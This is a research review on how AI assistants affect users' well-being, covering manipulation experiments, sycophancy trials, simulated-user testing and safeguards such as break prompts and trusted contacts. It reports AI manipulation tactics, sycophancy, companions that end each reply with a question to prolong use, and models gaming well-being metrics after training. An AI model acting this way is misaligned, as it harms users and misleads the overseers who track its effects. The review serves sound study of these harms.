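| Group | Replies with a manipulative tactic | Opponents who changed sides | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI told to manipulate | 30.3% | 49% | 40% |
| AI given only the goal | 8.8% | 46% | 39% |
| Cards | Not applicable | 31% | 34% |

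The AI changed more minds than the cards did. It used manipulative tactics more than three times as often in one AI group as in the other, but the team found no statistically significant difference in outcomes between the two.

Instructions to manipulate did increase the effect on some measures in the other subjects. In the health experiments, 55% of those who had preferred the other supplement changed their minds when the AI was told to manipulate, compared with 41% when it had only the goal. But the team graded tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether more frequent manipulation caused this difference.

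Results also varied by tactic. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely when the AI disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the model may have used appeals to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

The frequency of manipulation therefore did not consistently predict its effect. This may be partly because the grader struggled with subtle cases. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but only 57% on a harder set. People also struggled with subtle cases. On a few of the hard ones, the experts' agreement with the grader was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with ordinary raters was slightly below zero. When manipulative replies are this hard to recognise, a precise percentage of them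 is less informative than it appears.

### When a score is evidence of harm

As Ibrahim and colleagues argue in their framework for interaction harms, an automated score is evidence of harm to users only if studies with people have shown that the score predicts effects on users.

An AI assistant's score on an automated test can improve without making its users better off. In an invented example, a companion app claims to have missed the user in 30% of conversations, and 12% of its users have tried to cut down their use and failed. The developer trains the next version against a test that counts such claims, and they fall to 3% of conversations. But the new version ends most evenings with an unfinished story, which the test doesn't count, and in a trial 12% of its users still try to cut down and fail.

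The test may have been good before the developer used it for training. Earlier versions that more often claimed to miss people might really have had more users who couldn't stop talking to them. Training removed the claim but left whatever else kept people talking. A human study done before the training therefore can't show that the score is still valid afterwards, and someone has to repeat the study with the new version.

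A good check also needs more than two versions of the assistant. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment was strongest at a moderate level of relationship-seeking and weaker at the highest level. A test that counted relationship-seeking replies would rank the highest level as the riskiest, which would be wrong if attachment is the concern. Comparing only the lowest and highest levels would not reveal this error.

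Sycophancy tests have some of the best support, because the three-week trial described earlier found that a sycophantic assistant left people less satisfied with their social lives. But that trial compared deliberately different versions of one model, so it does not show what a five-point gap on a sycophancy test would mean for users.

Some replies are objectionable whatever their effect. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome, and argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it tries to bypass their reasoning. On that view, counting manipulative replies directly measures one kind of harm. The argument is convincing for manipulation, and more so for encouraging suicide, where no developer should wait for a trial before acting. It is much weaker for warmth or validation, which may do people good, so only the outcome can show whether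 a high score for them is bad.

### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing the customer. People were polite in 15% of their messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Simulated customers also tended to supply all the details at once and rarely got angry. The AI agent serving the customers completed 63.6% of tasks for people and up to 77.8% for simulated users.

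Testers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on the hardest ones. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating people. When Zhou and colleagues told one model how real customers behave, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

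Zhou and colleagues warn that their results, which come from tasks like changing a flight, may not apply to open-ended social conversation. The manipulation study offers a closer comparison, because the team also ran its policy conversations with simulated participants. In those runs, the rate of manipulative replies was 64.5% with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% without, more than double the rates with real people. The simulation correctly showed a higher rate with instructions, but it greatly overstated both rates. The team thinks simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. It could also instruct the model more aggressively when no real person was involved, which may explain some of the gap.

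A simulated user can also drift from its persona in long conversations. Kwok and colleagues cite research in which language models gave up their position under sustained pressure, and did so more as conversations lengthened. A simulated user told to distrust the assistant might therefore start trusting it only because the underlying model gives in easily, and a tester could mistake this for evidence that the assistant is persuasive. The AnthroBench conversations lasted five turns and those in the Kirgis study 20, while some of the delusions in real chat logs developed over weeks.

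Personas can also be stereotypes. The manipulation study used four types of simulated participants, combining high or low expertise with high or low resistance. A model told to play a lonely person will probably play a typical one, and the people most at risk may not be typical. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that detailed user profiles made simulated users more realistic. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes adding such detail by building each simulated user from one person's past Reddit posts. This helps a model imitate how someone writes, but it can't show what that person would do after three months with an AI companion.

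The most serious limitation of simulated users is that they are unlikely to reveal harms nobody has described yet, because their behaviour comes from their training data and instructions. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early simulated test of delusions, based its scenarios on existing reports and acknowledges that they may not cover every kind of delusional thinking. Simulated users also have no sleep or family relationships for an assistant to disrupt. If a tester asks one whether it feels lonelier after a month with the assistant, its answer will reflect what people have already written about chatbots and loneliness, so it can't show whether the assistant makes people lonelier.

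### Using automated tests for screening

Researchers who defend simulation mostly accept these limits. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many systems quickly, then repeating a smaller set of the tests with people and reporting whether the systems rank in the same order.

Using automated tests to choose which versions of an assistant to try with people would save a lot of work. Suppose a developer has 20 versions, and a trial of each would take 800 people. Testing them all would take 16,000 people, but testing only the three with the best automated scores would take 2,400. Developers can also repeat exactly the same test with simulated users after each update. They can't do this with human participants, who remember the previous test.

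Screening works only if the automated test ranks the versions roughly correctly, and a developer that runs trials only on the top-scoring versions won't find out whether it does. A fourth trial, on a version that scored badly, would give the developer some evidence and bring the total to 3,200 people. If users of that version did as well as users of the top-scoring ones, the developer would have good reason to doubt the test.

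Bad results are also more useful than good ones. If an assistant encourages a simulated user to stop taking medication, the developer has found a fault it can fix. An assistant that behaves well in a thousand simulated conversations may still behave badly with a real person who writes differently, has a longer history with it or wants something the testers did not think of. Moore and colleagues therefore warn against treating a strong result on DelusionEval as evidence that a model is clinically safe.

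## Which safeguards have been tested, and do they work?

Developers can test whether a safeguard changes the assistant's behaviour or whether it makes users better off. Most of the evidence they have published since 2025 is about the assistant's behaviour.

### What developers have changed since 2025

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and said that poor replies in mental health emergencies were more than 25% less common than with GPT-4o. In October it updated GPT-5 with the help of more than 170 clinicians. On an automated test of over 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, OpenAI scored the update as 97% compliant with its desired behaviour, up from 50% for the August version. Compliance rose from 27% to 92% in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and from 77% to 91% in those about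 suicide and self-harm.

Clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o and found 42% fewer undesired replies on emotional reliance, 39% fewer on severe mental health symptoms and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm. These improvements are large, but much smaller than the one in the automated scores, where compliance rose from 50% to 97%, which means 94% fewer failures. The two comparisons used different older models, so their results need not match. The clinicians' ratings still deserve more weight, because OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance.

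The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Whether that is good depends on what share of replies they approved. For example, if two raters each approved 80% of replies at random, they would agree 68% of the time.

In OpenAI's example of the behaviour it wants, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT answers, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you", and says the user deserves connection with others too. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A clinician rating this reply can't tell whether a lonely user will ring a friend or answer the question and talk for another hour, and different users might do either.

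The company has also added emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models, so it should notice if a new model does worse. Anthropic has also tested what its assistant writes, and has published evaluations of Claude's sycophancy and of how it handles conversations about suicide and self-harm.

### Less flattering and less human-like replies

Making an assistant less sycophantic has some of the best evidence of any safeguard, because the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues measured its effects on people. To create the neutral assistant, they had a model write each reply, then used a second request to a model to remove any language that validated or affirmed the user. A developer could do the same in a product, but each reply would need an extra request.

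People given this assistant were more satisfied with their social lives than people given the sycophantic one, but their mood was no better. The sycophantic assistant's effect on where people preferred to take their problems was not detectably larger among those with weaker social ties or more trust in AI advice, which is a reason to make the change for everyone.

Removing flattery makes a conversation less comforting, which many people will miss, but not noticeably less informative. In a separate experiment with 391 people, those who talked to the sycophantic assistant rated it 0.54 SD higher for emotional support and 0.73 SD higher for making them feel validated, while ratings of its practical information did not detectably differ. More than half preferred the sycophantic assistant when they could choose, so Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice of styles will be enough.

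The case for reducing assistants' warmth is less clear. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth increased attachment, and users came to like the less relationship-seeking assistants more over the weeks. But neither kind detectably improved users' health. Warmth may do more harm when an assistant is wrong. Yazan (2026) found that a warm conversational style made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's incorrect answers.

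Developers also need to know which human-like cues matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on this question. In one, a system that called itself "I" seemed no more human overall than one that called itself "the system". Banning the word "I" might therefore make sentences awkward without protecting users. In another, empathetic language made a chatbot seem more human when it was openly a chatbot, but not when it had a human name.

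Removing an assistant's voice might not help either, since the voice did not make people detectably lonelier or more dependent in the 28-day ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues.

Developers can make some changes without waiting for a trial. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on AI companions, recommends that an AI never express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests how chatbots respond to users who describe isolation from other people and near-total dependence on the chatbot. It argues that encouraging this is wrong whether or not AI companionship is good for people in general. The argument is persuasive because it is hard to think of a user who would lose anything valuable if chatbots stopped doing so.

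### Reminders that the assistant is an AI

Reminders that an AI companion is not human are meant to weaken users' attachment to it. Some places now require them. New York's rule, as Freire and colleagues describe it, calls for a notice at the start of an interaction, at most once a day, and another every three hours during continuing use. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour every evening would see one notice a day.

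Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology at two American universities, argue that such reminders may do nothing or make things worse. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper of February 2026. They say people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to software and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or spread gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. Reminders meant to weaken that attachment could therefore strengthen it.

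Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could hurt them. People who get comfort from a chatbot are often sad that it isn't human, and someone isolated may feel more alone on being told that their one source of support is a machine. One participant in the study by Nguyen and colleagues said, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt as if there was nobody else. At the extreme, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They point to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot.

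Users who already know that a companion is software can still believe that it has feelings. In the Kirk trial, a month with a warm assistant raised people's ratings of AI consciousness, although none of them had mistaken it for a human. A notice that reads "this is not a human" doesn't address that belief. A notice explaining that the companion isn't waiting and won't be hurt if the user leaves might relieve someone who stays out of guilt.

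Freire and colleagues describe three proposals by Birch that go further than a notice to break the illusion. Users could get a short introduction to how human-like cues work before they start. The product could regularly invite them to adjust the chatbot's personality, as players do with characters in role-playing games. The chatbot could also step out of character from time to time. Adjusting the personality seems the gentlest option, because it shows users that the character is a setting without telling them that they are alone.

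It is harder to tell whether reminding people that they are talking to an AI does harm. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research that found people feel less heard when they know a message came from AI. That could mean a reminder works, or that it takes away comfort. Labels may also fail to protect people from persuasion, since research cited in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

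This evidence covers labels on messages and the views of people who already have AI companions, so it doesn't establish how repeated reminders affect a lonely person over three months. According to Michigan State University (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them. A trial could randomly vary the wording and pause reminders for some users when a conversation becomes distressing. It would need to deliberately recruit isolated people and ask them the same day how they felt.

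### Break prompts

A break prompt is a message that suggests stopping after a long session. It is meant to help people who have lost track of time but leaves the decision to them. According to 9to5Mac (2025), OpenAI added break prompts to ChatGPT in August 2025 and said it would keep adjusting when they appear. Two later OpenAI safety announcements mention the prompts but give no figures for how many people take the break or feel better for it.

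One reason to doubt hourly break reminders is that the assistant may be encouraging the user to stay. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports interviews with people whose AI companions ended every turn with a question. One man told his companion that its words had made him feel better, which could have been a good place to stop. The companion asked him to say more about the feeling and added that it had all the time in the world for him. Users see dozens of such questions for each hourly reminder, so removing the questions might do more good.

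Break prompts may also miss many of the people they are meant to help. Among the young adults surveyed by Milton and colleagues, those who felt dependent on chatbots used them more often than others but not for longer at a time. Someone who opens an app thirty times a day for two minutes each time would never stay long enough to see a prompt. OpenAI has said that it judges success by return visits, not session length. That removes one incentive to prolong conversations, but frequent short visits like these would still count as success.

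A prompt would probably do little harm to most people. It might annoy them, or they might learn to dismiss it without reading it. Interrupting someone who is describing a crisis would be worse, so a developer should probably not show the prompt in such conversations.

### Age limits and age estimation

An age limit protects children by keeping them away from a product or its riskiest features. On 25 November 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of its young users, says that the company enforced its age rules weakly and that people could easily sign up with a false age. An age limit that can be evaded this way mostly stops children who give their real age.

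Age estimation software is meant to catch the rest by guessing a user's age from signs such as their face, writing or habits. The company may ask users for proof of age if they seem too young. Suppose a product has 10 million users, of whom 1 million are under 18. If the software recognises 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it will flag 900,000 minors and 450,000 adults. A third of the people it flags will be adults, who must then show identification or lose access, and it will miss 100,000 minors.

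Counting the accounts a company closes would show whether the limit keeps teenagers out, but not whether they are better off. Some will sleep more and see more of their friends. Others will lose a place to write stories or talk about their feelings, or move to a product with fewer protections. In the study of 3,843 adolescents described earlier, anxiety and depression came before dependence on AI, so taking the chatbot away may not relieve them.

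Researchers can't easily assign teenagers to a ban at random, but they could compare users who were a few months short of 18 when Character.AI's ban began with users who had just turned 18. The two groups should be very similar apart from their access. False ages would make the comparison less reliable. Many people also leave school or home at about 18, so researchers would need to check that the same difference between the age groups didn't exist before the ban.

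### Crisis help and trusted contacts

When a user talks about suicide, an assistant can give a helpline number and encourage them to call it. There is good evidence that assistants now do this more reliably. Besides the results above, OpenAI estimated that its latest models behaved as intended more than 95% of the time in long conversations about suicide and self-harm chosen for their difficulty. Common Sense Media (2026) ran an external test of Claude using accounts that represented teenagers aged 13 to 17. Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and kept to its position when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

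OpenAI also developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or harm to others that become clear only over time. OpenAI found in internal tests that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. The summaries therefore seem to have little downside for most users, but this result doesn't show whether they make people at risk safer.

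OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate a friend, relative or carer as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, and OpenAI aims to finish within an hour. If the staff agree the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up, with a request to check in on the user. The message contains no chat details or transcript.

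Trusted Contact is carefully designed, and involving a real person makes sense. In Li and colleagues' trial of first-year students, only those who texted another student became less lonely. But the researchers gave those students someone to text, whereas Trusted Contact helps only people who already have someone to nominate, and the most isolated users may have no one. Some people may also stop confiding in ChatGPT if they think it might alert someone, and a contact could react badly or be one cause of the user's distress.

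OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how many contacts check in or what happens next. The company could test the feature by inviting a random half of its users to nominate a contact, since refusing the feature to half of the people who want it would be hard to defend. If the invited users told someone about their distress more often than the others, or reached help sooner, the invitations would be the likely reason. Suicide is so rare that even a very large trial might not detect a change in it.

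### Friction that makes people think first

One safeguard is friction, which slows people down before they accept an assistant's answer. For example, they might have to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions, and a 2021 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that they can reduce overreliance on AI when people use it to make decisions.

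Giving people a way to check a chatbot's answers is not enough to prevent mistakes. Yazan gave participants access to web search and another conversational source, and they still relied on wrong answers. Whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots. Consulting additional AI sources was associated with higher accuracy, but using traditional web search was not. People who seek a second AI opinion may already be more careful, so testing whether checking improves accuracy would take a trial that requires some randomly chosen users to check.

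In August 2025 OpenAI added mild friction to ChatGPT's personal advice. According to 9to5Mac, if someone asks whether to end a relationship, ChatGPT should help them think it through instead of answering yes or no. The change could affect many decisions, since in the advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues, three quarters of the people who discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's suggestions. But someone who needs to leave an abusive partner may be worse off with a list of questions than with a clear answer. Researchers could use the Decision Regret Scale to test whether the change helps.

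For factual tasks, researchers need to check both how many planted errors people accept and whether friction has made them reject good answers.

### Notice and support when a product ends

Users of AI companions grieve when a company changes or withdraws them, as the reactions to the Replika update and the retirement of GPT-4o showed. Advance notice gives people time to say goodbye, save their conversations and arrange other support. According to *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of such losses, the evidence does not establish that emotional dependence on AI companions is a clinical disorder. These users should therefore be able to get support without being treated as ill.

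The way a relationship with an AI companion ends may also matter. Knox and colleagues describe the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet from the 1990s. Neglected pets died, which distressed the children, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and left. Knox and colleagues suggest that a similarly happy ending might make it easier to part with an AI companion. But it could also strengthen the belief that the companion has a life of its own, and an adult who has paid for a subscription may find the story insulting.

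Long notice could also prolong the distress. In the Kirk trial, people's sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose most when the study was about to finish. A company already planning to retire a product could randomly assign users to two or eight weeks' notice and offer half of each group a guided farewell. It could then measure grief and sleep one and three months after the shutdown. Nobody would lose a product they could otherwise have kept, so this is one of the easier safeguards to test.

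### A trial of break prompts

Break prompts are a good candidate for a proper trial because they are cheap and low-risk, and a developer can switch them on for some accounts and off for others. The following design is for an assistant with many millions of adult users.

The trial should include only people who would see a prompt. If the developer assigned all its users at random and only 10% ever had a long session, an effect of 0.05 SD on those people would average 0.005 SD across all users, and detecting it would take 100 times as many participants. The developer therefore invites users to join the trial the first time they talk to the assistant for an hour without a break. Those who agree fill in a short questionnaire, and the software then assigns them to a group at random.

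One group gets a prompt after every hour of continuous use, while the control group uses the same assistant without prompts. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin says that anyone judging a chatbot should ask "Compared to what?" Here, the useful comparison is with the product people would otherwise have.

The main outcome is the WHO-5 well-being score after 12 weeks, which is long enough for the novelty to wear off and for people to start dismissing the prompt by habit. Well-being is a better main outcome than time spent, even though the developer has time data for everyone, because spending less time is a benefit only if people are better off for it. The trial should still record time spent, to show whether the prompts changed anything, as well as sleep, loneliness, contact with friends and failed attempts to cut down.

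The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in SD. For *d* = 0.05 and 80% power, the answer is about 6,300. If the SD of WHO-5 scores is 20 points, that effect is 1 point out of 100. A developer could justify a nearly free feature for a benefit of that size.

The 6,300 people needed per group must all answer the last questionnaire, so if only 30% of participants do, the developer has to enrol 21,000 per group. It should also pay a random sample of the people who didn't answer to complete the questionnaire, since those who found the prompts irritating may have dropped out. Adjusting for people's scores at the start would reduce the number needed. If first and last scores have a correlation of 0.6, about 4,000 people per group with both scores are enough.

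A stopping rule, fixed in advance, sets when the trial should end early. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first good one would produce too many false positives. An independent committee could therefore check for success once, when half of the final answers are in, and stop only if *p* is below 0.005. The final analysis would then use a threshold of 0.048 instead of 0.05, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at about 5%. The rule for harm should be looser. The committee could check monthly and pause the prompts if well-being is lower in the group that gets them, with *p* below 0.05. The committee would be more likely to stop a harmless feature by mistake, but users would lose little if it did.

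If people spend less time with the assistant but their well-being doesn't change, the trial will still have been worthwhile, because it will have ruled out all but a tiny average benefit to well-being. With 6,300 people per group, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of zero would extend only about 0.035 SD in either direction. The developer should then stop presenting the prompts as protection and try another safeguard, such as ending fewer replies with a question.

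The trial could not rule out rare harm. Even if none of 6,300 people had a crisis after an interruption, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 2,100. The trial also could not reliably show whether prompts help lonely people more than others. That would take at least four times as many participants.

### Training models on long-term outcomes

The safeguards above correct an assistant after training. A more ambitious proposal is to change what the training rewards. Developers commonly ask people which of two replies they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and train the assistant to write replies that the second model scores highly. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so this method can teach sycophancy.

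Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build measures of users' long-term well-being into this process, so that short-term engagement no longer drives it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) similarly argues that regulation should separate emotional support by AI from engagement metrics. It also argues that the rules should cover general-purpose assistants, because people's preference for AI support grew during a month-long study, even though nobody had asked them to use AI for support.

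A developer might ask volunteers about their well-being before they start using a version of an assistant and again after three months. It could then train a model to predict the change in well-being from their conversations, and reward the assistant for replies that the model predicts will improve it.

The delay in measuring well-being is a serious problem. A rating applies to one reply, but a well-being score after three months covers 900 replies for someone who receives ten a day, and it doesn't show which of them helped. Most changes in a person's well-being are also unrelated to the assistant. If one of two equally common versions improves well-being by 0.05 standard deviations more than the other, the choice of version accounts for about 0.06% of the variance in well-being between users. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the scores arrive.

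A developer could use an early sign that predicts the later outcome, such as whether people have seen friends in the past week. But the sign, like an automated test score, may stop predicting the outcome once the developer trains a model to improve the sign.

The method also raises a privacy problem because it links intimate conversations to answers about mental health, which would be damaging if they leaked. Developers could keep the answers separate and compare only group averages, but then they would lose the detail needed to judge individual replies. Inferring well-being from chat text would avoid questionnaires, but it would mean assessing everyone's mental state. It may also be inaccurate, since the best classifier in the ChatGPT study by Sehgal and colleagues was only slightly better than guessing. If only volunteers took part, the assistant would learn what is good for the sort of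 person who volunteers, which may not suit other users.

Training could also improve the measure without improving anyone's life. Suppose half of 100 users score 70 for well-being and half score 40, for an average of 55. If the assistant becomes so unpleasant to the unhappy users that 25 of them leave, the average among the rest rises to 60. Including the users who left in the average would prevent this, but an assistant might also learn to cheer people up just before a survey, or persuade them to expect less from life. To detect this, developers would need some outcomes that they never use in training, such as reports from friends.

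An assistant might also score well while reducing people's autonomy. If it were rewarded for reducing loneliness, it might press people to socialise when they would rather be alone, without telling them why. For now, it would be more practical to run trials that compare specific behaviours, and train models to avoid the ones that leave people worse off. This is slower than using an automatic reward, but people can read the resulting rules and challenge them.

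| Safeguard | Evidence so far | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Less flattery | Greater satisfaction with social life in a three-week trial; no difference in mood | A trial of several months in a real product |
| Less human-like replies | Less attachment in a month-long trial; no detectable difference in health | Removing one cue at a time |
| AI reminders | Indirect, with arguments on both sides | Random wording and timing among isolated users |
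| Break prompts | In use, but OpenAI's announcements give no results for users | The 12-week trial above |
| Age limits | Easy to evade with a false age | Comparing users just under and just over 18 |
| Crisis referral | Better replies, according to clinicians and outside testers | Whether users seek and receive help |
| Trusted contact | A published procedure without outcome figures | Random invitations to nominate someone |
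| Friction | Less overreliance in decision tasks | Regret after personal decisions |
| Notice of withdrawal | Grief after sudden changes | Random notice periods, with and without support |

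## Who can do this research, and should protection wait for it?

The organisations that could study these harms have different strengths, and some of the most useful studies would need several of them to work together. A developer, for example, could quickly switch break prompts on for half its users, which a university couldn't do, but the developer has a financial interest in the result.

### Who holds the data and who can demand it

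Developers hold the logs of chatbot conversations. According to Mitchell and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, private companies own the vast majority of long-term records of ordinary use, and the public can't study them. Developers can also run randomised rollouts, releasing a feature to a random share of users before everyone else. Software companies often do this to see whether a change makes people use a product more. If they also asked both groups about loneliness or sleep, the rollout would become a randomised trial at little extra cost.

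Universities don't sell assistants, and they have researchers trained in questionnaires and long studies, but those researchers have difficulty getting access to the products. Kirk and colleagues needed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, to control an assistant's warmth by changing its internal workings. They describe the model as several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading systems, so their results may not carry over exactly to the assistants most people use.

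Governments can compel companies to disclose what they know. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to explain how they assess the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers (FTC, 2025). The FTC asked how they test for negative effects before and after release, make money from engagement, approve characters and enforce age limits. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

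Such an order can uncover studies that a company hasn't shared, but it can't provide results from trials that were never run. The inquiry also concentrates on minors, so it may reveal little about adults who become attached to chatbots. Replika's maker, Luka, is not among the seven companies. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

In October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate demands of more than 50 pages each, which can lead to litigation. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the agency wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and plans to make executives testify. The demands followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites, so they are unlikely to reveal much about companionship. But they show that a regulator can ask for far more than companies choose to publish.

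### When a developer studies its own product

A developer that studies its own product chooses the question, the measure and whether anyone outside sees the answer. It can mislead people without falsifying anything. Suppose a feature lowers well-being by 0.1 standard deviations. A trial with 800 people would show no drop about 8% of the time. A developer that ran a dozen such trials would have a 63% chance of getting at least one reassuring result, and it could publish the reassuring results and withhold the rest.

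Companies also have reasons not to study the harms of their assistants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). A user's gradual loss of contact with friends is all three. A company that finds harm may also have to give its results to a court, where they could help someone who is suing it.

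Outside researchers can have conflicts of interest too. A team that relies on a company for data may hesitate to publish something that could end its access, and a researcher known for warning about AI companions has a reputation to defend. Governments want successful AI industries as well as safe ones. When the FTC announced its inquiry, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, spoke of protecting children and of keeping the United States a global leader in AI.

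Company research can still be valuable. Only researchers with access to OpenAI's logs could have found that a small minority of heavy ChatGPT users accounted for much of the emotional use. But readers can't tell what else a company examined and left out.

### Ways to share data and control

Data donation lets researchers study chats without a company's permission. Users download their own chat histories and give them to researchers, as people did for several of the studies described earlier. But donors are volunteers, who may differ from other users, and they can delete embarrassing conversations first. Their chats may also contain secrets about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.

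Removing names does not make chat logs anonymous, because someone who has confided in an assistant for a year has probably mentioned their employer, street and illnesses. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device.

In a simple version, an app asks users whether they have tried and failed to cut down, then secretly tosses a coin for each of them. On heads it sends the true answer, and on tails it sends "yes" or "no" at random. A single "yes" therefore reveals little about the person. If the true share is *p*, the share of "yes" reports will be

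0.5*p* + 0.25

If 27% of the reports are "yes", the estimate of *p* is 4%. With a million users, the margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points. With 1,000 it would be about 5.5 points, which makes the method far more useful to a large company than to a small research team. The method would also work poorly for rare problems. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users showed heightened attachment in a given week, and even a million noisy reports would be too few to distinguish that from zero.

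Secure access gives outside researchers more detail. Approved researchers analyse the logs on a system that the company or a public body controls, and take away only totals and averages. Some governments already let researchers study tax and health records this way. The researchers choose their own questions, but they still depend on the company to supply complete data.

In a joint study, a company can change the product and supply the logs while a university designs the questionnaires and analyses the answers. The 28-day ChatGPT trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI shows that such cooperation is possible. To protect the university's independence, the two sides should agree before the study starts that the university can publish the results without the company's approval.

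Preregistration makes it harder to hide results if the company has to register every trial. Readers would then notice that eleven of the dozen trials in the example above were missing. Researchers can still change their plans if they say so. Kirk and colleagues, for example, changed how they grouped outcomes to correct for multiple tests. They disclosed the change and reported that the original grouping gave the same pattern of results.

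### Studying harm without causing it

Researchers who suspect that friendly assistants make people dependent have to be careful about giving them to volunteers. Informed consent is harder to obtain than in most studies, because taking part may change how much someone wants to continue. A person who would not have agreed on the first day to become attached to software may be happy to continue by the twentieth day. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets participants revisit their choices during a study, including what data they share.

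Kirk and colleagues built several protections for participants into their month-long trial. The UK AI Security Institute and an ethics committee at Oxford approved the trial, and all participants gave informed consent. During every conversation, participants could press a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, though they used it only for technical problems. Each week they received a debriefing with educational material related to their topics. At the end, the researchers explained the study's purpose and gave everyone resources on relationships between people and AI.

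These protections are well suited to sudden distress, but less so to the slow harm the trial was meant to detect. Someone who is becoming dependent on an assistant has little reason to press a button that ends the conversation. For the same reason, it is only mildly reassuring that 93.2% of participants said they enjoyed the study. Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing weeks. The bonuses probably made the results more reliable by reducing dropout, but they also gave anyone with doubts a reason to stay.

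The paper's main text mentions no renewal of consent and no rule for stopping the whole trial. A stopping rule could have required an independent committee to withdraw the warmest assistant if depression scores in that group rose by a set amount. Under a second rule, anyone whose own score rose sharply could have received a call from a clinician and the offer of a plainer assistant. Both rules would have needed health questionnaires during the month as well as before and after it.

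Researchers who run a trial of friendly assistants must also end any attachments it has created. The option to say goodbye partly measured attachment, but it also let participants end things properly. The researchers asked their last questions in the final session, so the trial can't show how long participants' sadness or their interest in AI companionship lasted. A survey a month later would have helped answer this and let the team offer support to anyone still upset.

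The trial was still justified, because companies already sell similarly warm assistants. A university researcher needs a committee's approval to make an assistant friendlier for a few hundred volunteers, while a company can usually do it for all its users in a routine update, without asking their consent or debriefing them.

### What the International AI Safety Report concludes about companions

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on the psychological effects of AI companions as early and mixed. Some studies link heavy use to more loneliness and emotional dependence, and to less contact with people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, or find no measurable effect on dependence or social health. The effects seem to depend on the user, the chatbot's design and how the person uses it. Bengio and colleagues see no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness,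 but they think people who are already vulnerable may use AI more, and that it may be more likely to worsen their symptoms.

Some researchers blame the uncertainty partly on a shortage of long-term studies and partly on limited access to records of real use. There is also no agreed definition of autonomy in human-AI interaction. The evidence on practical skills is a little more concrete. In one study, after several months of using AI, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

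This summary was fair when it appeared in February 2026. Later work, such as the three-week sycophancy trial, has clarified the evidence on particular behaviours, but not on companions as a whole.

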